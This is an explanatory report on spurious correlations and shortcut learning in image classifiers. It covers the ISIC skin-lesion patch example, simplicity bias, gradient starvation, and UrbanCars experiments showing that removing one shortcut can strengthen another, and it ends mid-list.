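# Why removing one spurious correlation from a model can leave others in place

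## What are spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounders?

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, paired with the correct answers, or labels. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the model can use any pattern that helps. Some of these patterns are part of the task, but others are accidents of how people collected the examples. A model that depends on an accidental pattern can score well in the laboratory and then fail in use. Researchers study this failure under several names, including spurious correlation, shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but took its answers from the faces of the people asking. Many of the fixes start from one pattern that somebody has noticed, though the same data may contain others.

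Skin cancer classification is a well-studied example. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, trained and tested a classifier to separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using 21,804 photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive. In 8,973 of the benign photographs, a coloured oval patch lies on the skin near the lesion, while none of the malignant photographs has one. (Nauta and colleagues identify the patches as colour-calibration charts; Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids.) The classifier learned to associate the patches with benign lesions, so when the researchers pasted patches into malignant photographs, it missed most of the cancers it had caught before.

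A *cue* is any feature of the input that carries information about the label, whether or not the model uses it. The patch and the lesion's appearance are both cues. The *core feature* is the one that should determine the answer, here the lesion itself. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model uses it to make predictions. Because shortcuts depend on the model as well as the data, two models trained on the same photographs can have different ones.

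The distinction has a formal version in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers. There, an attribute *a* correlates with a label *y* when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

which is to say that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A trained model may exploit only some of the attributes that meet this condition. In the ISIC photographs the patch meets it easily: 88.5% of all the lesions are benign, but the figure is 100% among photographs with a patch and 80.5% among those without.

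But the inequality alone can't separate a spurious cue from a core feature. The lesion's appearance satisfies it too, since otherwise training on photographs of lesions would be pointless. Surveys disagree about what to add. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts any correlation between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to the task as spurious, however strong it is. The patch is a good argument for the second definition, because it predicts "benign" without exception in this collection.

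One more term is useful for seeing where a model fails. A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and cue values. With two labels and one cue that is either present or absent, there are four groups, and Nauta and colleagues' counts fill them very unevenly:

| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8,973 | 10,325 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,506 |

The empty cell, malignant photographs with patches, is the dangerous one because it represents the patients whose cancer a patch-reliant classifier would miss. To measure accuracy in this group, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) added patches to 60 malignant photographs for validation and 479 for testing.

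### Two meanings of "confounder"

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that distorts an estimate of how one thing affects another. The textbook example is a common cause of both. Hot weather increases ice-cream sales and drownings, so the two rise together although neither causes the other.

Statisticians traditionally defined a confounder as a variable, already in place before the exposure under study, that is associated with the exposure and also with the outcome among people with the same exposure. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition is inadequate because adjusting for some variables that meet it introduces bias instead of removing it. After comparing six candidate definitions, they settle on one in which a variable C is a confounder if, for some set of other variables X, adjusting for X and C together removes all confounding,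 but adjusting for any smaller subset of these variables does not. Confounding is removed when, among people with the same values of X and C, who received the exposure is independent of how they would have fared under it.

Machine-learning writers often use "confounder" much more loosely, for any feature that misleads a model by correlating with the label. Nauta and colleagues, for example, call the patch itself the confounder. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches entered the archive through a study of moles in children, whose investigators placed the patches next to healthy lesions. Which study a photograph came from therefore affects both whether it shows a patch and whether the lesion is benign, so a statistician would call the source study the confounder.

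From here on, this report uses "confounder" in the loose machine-learning sense, because so much of the literature on repairs does, and "common cause" for the statistical meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning, which would be tidier. An *unknown confounder* is a misleading feature that the people building or testing the model have not identified.

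### Where spurious correlations come from

A common cause can produce a spurious correlation before anyone collects data. A standard example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. A bird's anatomy and abilities influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so water in the background is correlated with the label "waterbird" in nature. A larger and more representative sample of bird photographs would reproduce the correlation.

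Selecting data can create correlations that may not exist outside the dataset. The ISIC patches are an example of this as well as of a common cause, because the archive included one study's photographs of harmless moles with patches but no photographs of malignant lesions with patches. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) describes a similar problem in medical speech recordings. Investigators often record patients in one room and healthy controls in another, so a model can appear to detect the disease when it is detecting the room.

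The remaining source is chance. Suppose a dataset has 20 images, and a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the label agrees with it on each image with probability one half. The feature will match the label on 15 or more of the 20 images about 2% of the time. An image has many features, though, and among a thousand independent ones like this, about 21 would match the label that often. Such chance correlations tend to fade as the dataset grows, but collecting more data from the same source does not weaken the ISIC patch's correlation with the label.

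Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends partly on the task. If the task were to classify the habitat in the bird photographs, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be the misleading one. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. The most common objection, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. In 36%, it was that the feature is irrelevant to the task. Others objected that a human would not use the feature, or that using it does harm. Only 12 papers relied on the causal definition that statisticians would give.

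A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense but not under the definition used here, which depends on whether the association holds reliably elsewhere. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which vary together because the phase of the moon drives both. That correlation is spurious in statistics, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well because the relationship is stable. For most purposes, then, it would not count as spurious here.

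"Elsewhere" also has to mean somewhere in particular, since no model can generalise to every set of data. Suppose a clinic's staff place patches only beside moles they have already judged harmless. A classifier that relies on the patches would be accurate there, though it would only repeat the staff's judgement. The same classifier would be dangerous at a clinic that puts a patch beside every lesion. Calling its correlation spurious is therefore a judgement about where the model will be used.

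### Why ordinary testing misses the problem

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training. Often they obtain these by splitting one collection at random, as Nauta and colleagues did, with 80% of the photographs for training and 20% for testing. A random split gives both portions roughly the same mixture of groups, and that is where the trouble lies. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

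accuracy = Σ p(g) × accuracy(g),

where p(g) is the share of test examples that fall in group *g*. For malignant lesions with a patch, the share is zero. A model could get every such case wrong and its score would not move. Meanwhile, the rule "if there is a patch, answer benign" gets 41% of the collection right without using the lesion at all.

Relying on a shortcut can even raise a model's test score. Nauta and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 75.0% of the benign lesions in the full test set, but only 53.7% when they left out the photographs with patches, though they caution that those photographs may also show lesions that are easier to classify. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation data used to choose between candidate models often contain the same correlations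 as the training data, so developers often get no earlier warning.

Testing on held-out data can reveal a correlation that arose by chance in the training set, because a separate draw will usually lack it and accuracy will drop. Common causes and selection affect the training and held-out data alike, so exposing the correlations they produce requires test data that differ from the training data in the right way, for instance by coming from another hospital or by containing groups that the original collection lacks.

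### What a repair changes, and what its success shows

"Removing" a shortcut can mean different things. The most direct method is to delete the cue from the inputs, as Nauta and colleagues did when they painted artificial skin over the patches and retrained the classifier on the altered photographs.

Rebalancing the data keeps the cue but breaks its link with the label, either by adding examples or by giving more weight to rare groups. Weighting alone can't help with malignant lesions that have patches, because the archive contains none.

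Researchers can also change the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, rather than the data. *Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data with no correction for shortcuts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error in the group where it is highest. Rieger and colleagues instead added a penalty for any importance the model gives to the patch, with a setting that controls the penalty's weight relative to ordinary prediction error.

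Editing changes a model after training. One method that Delzer and Bender tested estimates which direction in the model's internal representation corresponds to the cue, then projects it out so that later layers cannot use it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also tests a newer editing method on the ISIC patches.

In the forms described here, each of these operations requires someone to identify the cue, or at least to sort examples into the groups it defines. The usual evidence of success is also limited to that cue. If a repaired classifier gives the same answer for a photograph with a patch and a copy with the patch removed, that is good evidence that it no longer relies on the patch. But everything else in the two images is identical, including any ruler beside the lesion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier relies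 on rulers.

Rulers may be the source of another spurious correlation. Nauta and colleagues note that ruler markings occur more often with malignant lesions, and in a few photographs their classifier's estimated probability of cancer fell when they painted over the markings. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that the human annotations for the ISIC photographs mark only the patch, and so do not specify all the spurious correlations in the data.

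A successful repair shows that a model relies less on the named cue, but does not by itself show whether the model relies on cues that nobody named. Ferrer and colleagues describe a case from speech processing in which even the named cue is hard to test for. To find out whether recording conditions reveal the label, a researcher can train a classifier on only the silent parts of the recordings. If it performs better than chance, something about the room or the microphone correlates with the label. Noise reduction may then lower the classifier's accuracy on the silences to chance, but the correlation may still remain in the parts where people are talking.

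This doesn't imply that the repair failed, or that every dataset contains a second shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* goes further and warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit others, possibly unknown ones. To check that, researchers have to measure the model's reliance on a second cue before and after the repair, which they can only do for a cue they already know about.

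## Why would a model turn to another shortcut once one is removed?

Standard training lowers a model's average error using whatever cues in the data help. A repair aimed at one cue, A, removes the benefit of using A. If another cue, B, also predicts the label, using B still lowers the error.

Choosing the model with the best test score can also favour one that relies on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression where the label depends only on the core feature, plus some noise, and the spurious feature merely correlates with the core feature. Given enough data and no penalty on large weights, the fitted model hardly uses the spurious feature. Developers often add such a penalty because it lowers the error on new data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty that lowers this error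 most falls in a range where strengthening the penalty increases the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

### An example with three cues

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and three yes-or-no cues. Cue A agrees with the label in 95% of examples, cue B in 93% and the core feature in 90%. The cues are independent given the label, which means among examples with the same label, knowing one cue doesn't help predict the others.

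Bayes' rule then gives the best possible predictor. Each cue counts towards the label it points to, with a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label. The weights are 2.94 for A, 2.59 for B and 2.20 for the core feature. Any two of them add up to more than the third, so the predictor amounts to a majority vote. It is right whenever at least two cues are right:

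(0.95 × 0.93 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.93 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.07 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.93 × 0.90) = 0.985

Suppose a researcher notices A, edits the training examples so that A is random with respect to the label, and retrains the model. A's weight falls to zero and the other two weights don't change. B's weight (2.59) is larger than the core feature's (2.20), so the model now always gives the answer B points to. The core feature affects only the model's confidence, which is 99% when the two features agree and 60% when they disagree.

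This model would pass the usual test. On data where A is random, it scores 93% whether or not A agrees with the label, so its accuracy gap for A is zero, down from 15.6 percentage points before the repair. A model that used only the core feature would also have no gap but would score 90%, so anyone choosing between the two on this test would pick the one that uses B.

Splitting the examples by whether A and B agree with the label reveals the damage:

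| | Standard training | After removing A | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both agree | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Only A misleads | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Only B misleads | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| A and B both mislead | 0% | 0% | 90% |

When only shortcut B is misleading, the model from standard training gets 90% of examples right because shortcut A offsets B and the core feature determines the prediction. Removing A leaves nothing to offset B, so accuracy on these examples falls to zero even though B's weight is still 2.59.

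### Persistence and amplification

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a repaired model may exploit other shortcuts. This could mean that they remain after the repair (persistence), or that the model relies on them more than it would have after standard training (amplification).

B persists as long as it helps predict the label and the repair leaves it alone. Amplification requires more, and whether it has happened can depend on the measure. In the three-cue example, the repair does not change B's weight. But before the repair, reversing B would have changed the model's answer only in the 14% of examples where A and the core feature disagree. Afterwards, it would change every answer. The model's reliance on B is therefore unchanged when measured by weight, but has grown about sevenfold when measured by B's effect on predictions, which are what people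 who use the model will care about.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when this kind of amplification occurs for any number of independent cues. Take a group in which the core feature is right. Its margin, M, is the weight of the core feature, plus the weights of the shortcuts that agree with the label, minus the weights of those that mislead. Removing an agreeing shortcut of weight s turns the group from right to wrong exactly when

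0 < M ≤ s.

In the example, when only B misleads, M is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.59 = 2.55. That is less than A's weight of 2.94, so removing A makes the model fail. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

But Alavi also proved that accuracy in the worst group never falls as a repair covers more shortcuts. All the remaining shortcuts mislead in that group, so removing one can't take away support for the right answer. In the table, accuracy there stays at 0%. A repair also doesn't have to remove every shortcut. If the core feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts, the model is right whenever the core feature is. If B had agreed with the label in 88% of examples instead of 93%, its weight would have been 1.99, and the repaired model would have followed the core feature, with B still present but not changing any answers.

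Alavi's experiments suggest that this account applies fairly well to deep networks, even though such networks don't add up independent cues this neatly. One network learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four planted shortcuts, including a colour tint and a border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. When Alavi removed a shortcut that pointed to the correct label and left one that pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. The equivalent losses were only 4 to 6 points on bird photographs, with a network already trained on a large image collection. Alavi saw a similar trade-off on UrbanCars, a benchmark with two planted shortcuts.

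Removing a further shortcut was predicted not to affect groups whose misleading shortcuts the repair had already covered, but these groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi's explanation is that the network sometimes misjudged the animal itself, and shortcuts that agreed with the correct label had been compensating for those errors. The losses also depend on how complete the repair is. When simulations edited only half of the training examples, the targeted shortcuts kept some of their weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

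### Correlated cues

B's weight stayed fixed in the example because the cues were independent given the label. If A and B are correlated for some further reason, such as the same scanner leaving two different marks on its images, removing A can increase B's weight as well. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the label y depends on both cues, and that A can be written partly in terms of B:

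y = a + b·B + c·A + u

A = d + f·B + e

Here u and e are the parts that the equations leave unexplained. Substituting the second line into the first gives

y = (a + cd) + (b + cf)·B + (ce + u).

A regression that omits A will therefore estimate B's weight as b + cf instead of b. If b is 0.2, c is 0.5 and f is 0.6, B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The weight rises when c and f have the same sign, falls when they have opposite signs, and stays the same when either is zero. The extra cf is an error if the goal is to estimate B's own effect, but a model that only has to predict y makes the best use of B by including it once A is gone.

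However, a larger weight does not always mean more reliance. In a least-squares fit of the three-cue example, with each cue and the label coded as +1 or −1, removing A raises B's weight from 0.33 to 0.59, because cues that all track the label also correlate with one another. But the core feature's weight rises in the same proportion, from 0.22 to 0.40, so the balance between the two is unchanged, as in the log-odds version. B gains on the core feature only if removing A raises B's weight by a larger proportion than the core feature's, as it would if A and B came from the same scanner.

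When training data is scarce, removing one feature can also make the weights on others grow. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and they assumed that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to. Their simplest case has a single training example with a target of 2, in which one core feature and two spurious features each equal 1 and two other core features equal 0. The smallest weights that fit this example are 2/3 on each of the three active features. If one spurious feature is removed, the weights on the other spurious feature and the active core feature rise to 1 each.

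In this example, removing one shortcut makes the model worse on new data, even though the core feature gains as much weight as the surviving shortcut. The surviving shortcut also varies with another core feature, one that was 0 in training, and it varies in the wrong direction. That feature's true weight is 2, but its effective weight is −2 in the model with both shortcuts and −3 in the model with one.

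Khani and Liang found a modest effect of the same kind in a network that predicted from celebrity photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick, with hair colour and earrings as the spurious features. They compared its ordinary accuracy with its accuracy when the earrings feature took whichever value was worst for each person. Removing hair colour widened the difference from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Among people with earrings but no lipstick, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. (The paper labels the features inconsistently, and this is the reading that fits its other results.)

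### Repairs that discard data

Rebalancing often means discarding examples. In 10,000 examples from the three-cue dataset, cue A disagrees with the label in about 500. To make A uninformative this way, a researcher would keep those 500 and another 500 in which A agrees with the label, and discard the other 9,000. The smaller dataset contains less evidence about everything else, including the core feature.

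This matters most when the core feature is complicated. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, in bits, is

L + N × D,

where L is the length of a description of the model, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A model that uses the core feature may be long to describe but cheap per example, while a shortcut is short to describe but makes more mistakes. The core feature becomes worthwhile only when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If using it takes 800 more bits and saves 0.2 bits per example, the threshold is 4,000 examples. A learner of this kind would use the core feature with the original 10,000 examples and switch to B with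 the 1,000 that survive rebalancing.

Those numbers are invented, and Marty and colleagues did not study rebalancing. They did find that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits changed the features they used as the dataset grew, in line with the theory. More data does not solve the problem if the shortcut predicts the label better than the core feature does, as B does in the three-cue example. Under their theory, a model could also learn a complicated spurious cue from a large dataset that it would not learn from a small one, in which case discarding data could protect the model.

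Balancing also doesn't guarantee that the model stops using A. Khani and Liang showed that with fewer examples than features, a model can put weight on a spurious feature even if that feature is independent of the label in the training data, because the weight also depends on the other features.

### Why simple features win

Even if two features predict the label equally well, a network may learn only the simpler one, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. The simplest features need one piece, while a "five-slab" feature, in which the two labels alternate across five bands, needs four.

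Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one single-cut feature and many five-slab features, each of which could predict the label perfectly. The networks used only the single-cut feature, and scrambling all the others had no effect on their answers. When the researchers deleted that feature and trained the same kinds of network again, the networks learned the five-slab features and reached 100% accuracy. This is the most extreme form of amplification, because reliance on the five-slab features went from none to complete.

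Whether removing a shortcut helps depends on which feature the network learns next. In another of their datasets, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard networks ignored the vehicles completely, although one of them could classify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. Removing the digit is a good repair if the vehicle is the core feature, but if the next simplest feature is another shortcut, the network may well learn that instead. In a third dataset, which had one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features, the networks relied on the five-slab feature alone.

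One explanation is gradient starvation, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, under which each example pushes the model's output toward the correct label with a strength of one minus the probability the model gives that label. With two labels, this strength starts at about 0.5. Once a strong feature has brought the model to 99% confidence in the correct label, the strength is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was, so the example does little to teach the model anything else.

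*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a theorem about two features that overlap in the training examples. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so strengthening one feature reduces the network's response to the other. The same inequality implies that weakening the dominant feature increases the response to the weaker one, and if the weaker one is also a shortcut, that is amplification. The proof assumes a very wide network, two labels and only slight overlap between the features. The paper illustrates the problem with a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, from which a network would learn to follow arrows. Erasing the arrows might force it to learn chess, but if the book also happened to print the piece to be moved in bold, it would probably learn that.

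How common a shortcut is also affects how fast a network learns it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how adjusting a network to fit one example changes its output on the others. The kernel can be split into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. In very wide networks trained with squared error, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is therefore learned ten times as fast. Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and clustered data, patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. Shortcuts tend to be among these patterns because most training examples share the shortcut.

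The advantage can last after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction has magnitude

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that m is 1, and compare a cluster holding 47.5% of the examples with one holding 2.5%. When v is 0.5, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05. When v is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, so the larger cluster's advantage comes mostly from variation among the examples.

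Lim and colleagues' theory implies that if a repair eliminates the pattern a model learns fastest, the next fastest takes its place, and that may not be the core feature. They did not test this by removing a shortcut. The theory also supports the claim that other shortcuts persist better than the claim that they grow stronger. In the formula, one direction's weight does not depend on another's, so removing one shortcut would leave the weight on another unchanged as long as the cluster shares and variance stayed the same. Gradient starvation does predict that the remaining shortcut would grow stronger, because in that account the features compete.

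Another condition, for a linear model with one core and one spurious feature, comes from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). The model favours the spurious feature when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the core. Balancing the data for A lowers its α to 0.5 and makes the left side zero. B has its own strength and its own α, which the balancing need not change.

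### How far the bias can be changed

Simplicity bias is not a fixed property of neural networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input, could steer networks towards either the digit or the photograph in images that combined the two. With enough training, though, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images with a different way of identifying a network's most important features, and found networks that did use the vehicles.

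The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which concentrates on the dominant feature, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly. On handwritten digits with a spurious pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Choosing between them would require knowing how strong the shortcut is.

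A larger model may rely on a spurious cue more or less than a smaller one, depending on the task. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, used synthetic data to vary task difficulty. When the core feature was complicated but fully predictive, larger networks relied less on the spurious cue. When the core feature was too noisy to give perfect accuracy, as in the three-cue example, larger networks relied on the spurious cue more, especially if few training examples broke the correlation.

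Finally, a network can only fall back on the core feature if it has learned it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained different parts of image networks on data with and without a shortcut. Early layers contributed to shortcut reliance mostly by encoding the spurious feature, while deeper layers contributed mostly by losing information about the core feature. A repair that adjusts only the last layer may then have little information about the core feature to use. In Alavi's cat-and-dog experiment, retraining the whole network on images with all four shortcuts randomised brought worst-group accuracy to about 71%, compared with 19% when only the last layer was retrained. On the bird photographs, where the network had learned useful features before it saw the shortcuts, retraining the last layer was enough to reach 95.7%.

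## What happens when researchers plant several shortcuts at once?

The simplest way to test whether repairing one shortcut strengthens another is to plant both in the same dataset. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset for this purpose, and several later studies have reused it.

Each image shows a car in the centre, with a background scene and a smaller object to the car's right. The classifier must label the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The background is also either urban (such as an alley or crosswalk) or country (such as a forest road or field road), and the object is either urban (a fire hydrant or stop sign) or country (a cow or horse). The car is the core feature, while the background and object are planted shortcuts. In the 8,000 training images, each shortcut matches the car type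 95% of the time, and the two shortcuts are independent given the car type.

Two car types, two backgrounds and two objects make eight groups of very different sizes. Across urban and country cars combined, the background and object both match the car type in about 7,220 training images. Only the object matches in 380 images, only the background matches in another 380, and neither matches in 20.

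Li and colleagues calculate ordinary accuracy as an average over the groups, weighted by these training shares. The background gap is the drop from that average to accuracy on images where only the background misleads. The object gap is the same measure for images where only the object misleads, and a third gap covers images where both cues mislead. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, depends mainly on images where both cues mislead, so it can fail to show that a model relies less on one shortcut but more on the other.

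After standard training, a ResNet-50 (a common type of image network) had an ordinary accuracy of 97.6%. Its background gap was 15.3 points and its object gap was 11.2. When both cues were misleading, the gap was 69.2 points, so the network got only 28.4% of those images right, much worse than guessing. The two single gaps add up to just 26.5 points because, when one cue misleads, the other still supports the right answer, which is the accidental support that Alavi described.

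### Repairs that use shortcut labels

Group DRO and subsampling both need shortcut labels, which record the value of a cue in each training image. Li and colleagues tried each method with background labels alone, with object labels alone, and with both.

In group DRO, the researcher sorts the images into groups by car type and by whichever cue labels are available. Training then minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in g),

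where the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In practice, each group has a weight. At every step, the training procedure computes each group's average loss, L, and multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηL). It then rescales the weights to sum to one and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose η is 0.01, and one group's loss stays at 2.0 while another's stays at 0.1. The first group's weight grows about 1.9% faster per step, so if the two start out equal, it is 6.7 times as large after 100 steps.

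With background labels only, there are four groups, one for each combination of car type and background. Standard training does worst on urban cars with country backgrounds and country cars with urban backgrounds, about 200 images each. Group DRO gives these two groups more weight, so the background no longer predicts the label well. But in 190 of each 200 images, the object still matches the car type. A model can therefore do well in all four groups by relying on the object, and the objective does not discourage this.

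In subsampling, a cruder method, the researcher discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains as usual. With object labels only, the smallest groups are urban cars with country objects and country cars with urban objects. Each makes up 5% of its class's 4,000 images, or about 200, so balancing the four groups leaves about 800 images. The object now matches the car in half of them, which makes it useless as a cue. The background still matches in about 760, and the number of images where it doesn't match has fallen from 400 to about 40.

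The results, averaged over six runs, were:

| Labels available | Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Standard training | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | Standard training | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
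| Object | Group DRO | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | Subsampling | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

A negative gap means accuracy was higher than usual. Standard training has three slightly different rows because the researchers used the available labels to choose when to stop training.

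Whenever a method had labels for only one cue, the gap for that cue shrank and the gap for the other grew. With background labels, group DRO cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points but raised the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9. With object labels, subsampling raised the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2. Two other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same trade-off, whichever cue was labeled.

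The growth could reflect more weight on the remaining cue or only the loss of accidental support. Converting the gaps back into accuracies gives some idea of which happened:

| | Both agree | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

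Under standard training, accuracy on images with a misleading object was 86.4% or 28.4%, depending on the background. After group DRO, the two figures were closer, at 69.1% and 39.5%, but their average fell only slightly, from 57.4% to 54.3%. Most of the growth in the object gap therefore seems to come from the background helping the model less.

Subsampling seems to have done more damage. Accuracy when both cues mislead rose only from 28.4% to 30.7%, although removing the influence of a misleading object should help a good deal there. The background probably also gained influence relative to the car, perhaps because subsampling discarded nine-tenths of the data. Group DRO used the same object labels but kept all 8,000 images, and its background gap rose about a third as much, to 31.4 points.

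Accuracy on images where both cues mislead improved in all four of these one-label repairs, as Alavi's theorem about worst groups would predict. If this were the only figure reported, all four would look like successes. But images where only one particular cue misleads are 19 times as common in the training data as images where both do, so a developer might reasonably prefer the unrepaired model.

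With both sets of labels, all three gaps shrank, but ordinary accuracy fell. Group DRO lost 6 points. Subsampling lost more than 26, which is unsurprising because the smallest of the eight groups has about 10 images, so balancing them leaves only about 80. Domain Independent training did better. It trains a separate output layer for each combination of background and object, so neither cue varies among the images used to train a given layer. Its gaps were 2.2 and 1.0 points, with no loss when both cues were misleading, and its ordinary accuracy was 89.0%.

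Ordinary accuracy should fall somewhat, since both shortcuts are useful on most images. But these results don't show how far it has to fall, because every method that balances the eight groups depends heavily on the same 20 images.

### Repairs that change the images

Li and colleagues also tested methods that need no shortcut labels. Some are routine ways of altering training images to improve accuracy, and they did not all make a trade:

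| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reduced every gap and slightly raised ordinary accuracy, but the model still failed on most images where both cues were misleading. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs to counter gradient starvation, cut the object gap by two-thirds and nearly halved the gap for images where both cues were misleading. It narrowed the background gap by 0.3 points, too little to mean much.

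CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area, is the clearest case of amplification. It nearly tripled the background gap, perhaps because the background covers more of each image than the car does.

Some of the other increases that Li and colleagues count as amplification are much less convincing, because standard training's background gap itself ranged from 14.6 to 15.4 points depending on which labels determined the stopping point. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, raised the background gap from 15.3 to 15.8 points. Another method, which greys out the car in some images and replaces the background with noise in others, raised it to 16.0 while eliminating the object gap. Methods that infer the missing shortcut labels often caused larger changes, reducing one gap while widening another.

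The best result came from Last Layer Ensemble, which Li and colleagues designed themselves. It works as follows:

1. The researchers cut out the cars and objects and make two kinds of edited image. In one, a car and its object appear on a background taken from an image of the other car type. In the other, the car keeps a background from its own type but appears with an object from the other.
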